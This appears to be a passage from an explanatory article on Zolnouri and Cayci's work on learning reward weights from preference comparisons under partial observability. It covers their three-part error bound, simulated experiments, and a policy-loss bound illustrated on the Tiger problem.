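The condition is also easier to meet when observations are less informative, because a learner with a wrong model can misread an informative observation and change its belief a lot in the wrong direction. The observability condition for planning instead requires informative observations, which make old information matter less.

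### Three sources of error

Zolnouri and Cayci's main theorem splits the error in the learned weights into three parts. With $N$ comparisons, $d$ features, runs of $T$ steps and an average belief error of at most $\epsilon_b$, the bound has the form

$$\underbrace{\frac{c_1}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}}_{\text{too few comparisons}} + \underbrace{\frac{c_2\,T\,\epsilon_b}{\rho\sqrt{\zeta}}}_{\text{wrong beliefs}} + \underbrace{c_3\sqrt{\zeta}}_{\text{regularisation}},$$

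apart from logarithmic factors. The numbers $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ depend on the problem, and $\zeta$ is a small amount added to keep the calculation stable when the comparisons say little about some features. More comparisons shrink only the first part. With the recommended $\zeta$, the other two are proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon_b}$ when $\epsilon_b$ is small, so halving them requires a belief error four times smaller.

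The factor $\rho$ measures how much a single preference reveals when the difference in reward is as large as possible. It can shrink exponentially with the length of the runs. In the reward experiment below, $\rho$ is about 0.1 for runs of ten steps, but it would be about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for runs of 100 steps.

The experiments test each stage separately on simulated data. In the first, Zolnouri and Cayci ran correct and slightly wrong models on the same histories. The gap between the models' beliefs rose at first and then levelled off, and was larger when $\alpha$ was larger. In the second, they estimated the model from records without the hidden states. After 20 rounds, the median error had fallen to about 42% of its starting value. They had selected the five models in this test for meeting the theory's conditions, so the result does not show how often other models would meet them.

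The third experiment added errors directly to the features instead of running a belief update with a wrong model. It used between 10 and 50,000 comparisons, and average belief errors from 0.05 to 0.30. The error in the weights fell with more comparisons and was generally larger when the beliefs were less accurate.

Every measured error was below the theoretical bound, but the bound is very loose. At the smallest belief error tested, its second and third parts add up to about 8, even with unlimited comparisons, while the limits on the features and weights alone keep the error below 4. The theorem correctly predicts the trends in this experiment but does not guarantee an accurate reward.

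Someone who wants to act on the learned reward must still solve the forward problem of finding a good policy for it. Zolnouri and Cayci treat this as a separate step and leave it to future work, though they bound how much the value of a given policy changes when the learned weights replace the true ones.

If the model is correct and each reward is within $e$ of the truth, a policy that the solver has certified to within $g$ of optimal for the learned reward loses at most

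$$\frac{2e}{1-\gamma} + g$$

under the true reward. In Tiger, errors of at most 0.1 in each reward and a solver gap of 0.07 would limit the loss to 0.87. Better preference data can reduce $e$, but only more planning can reduce $g$.
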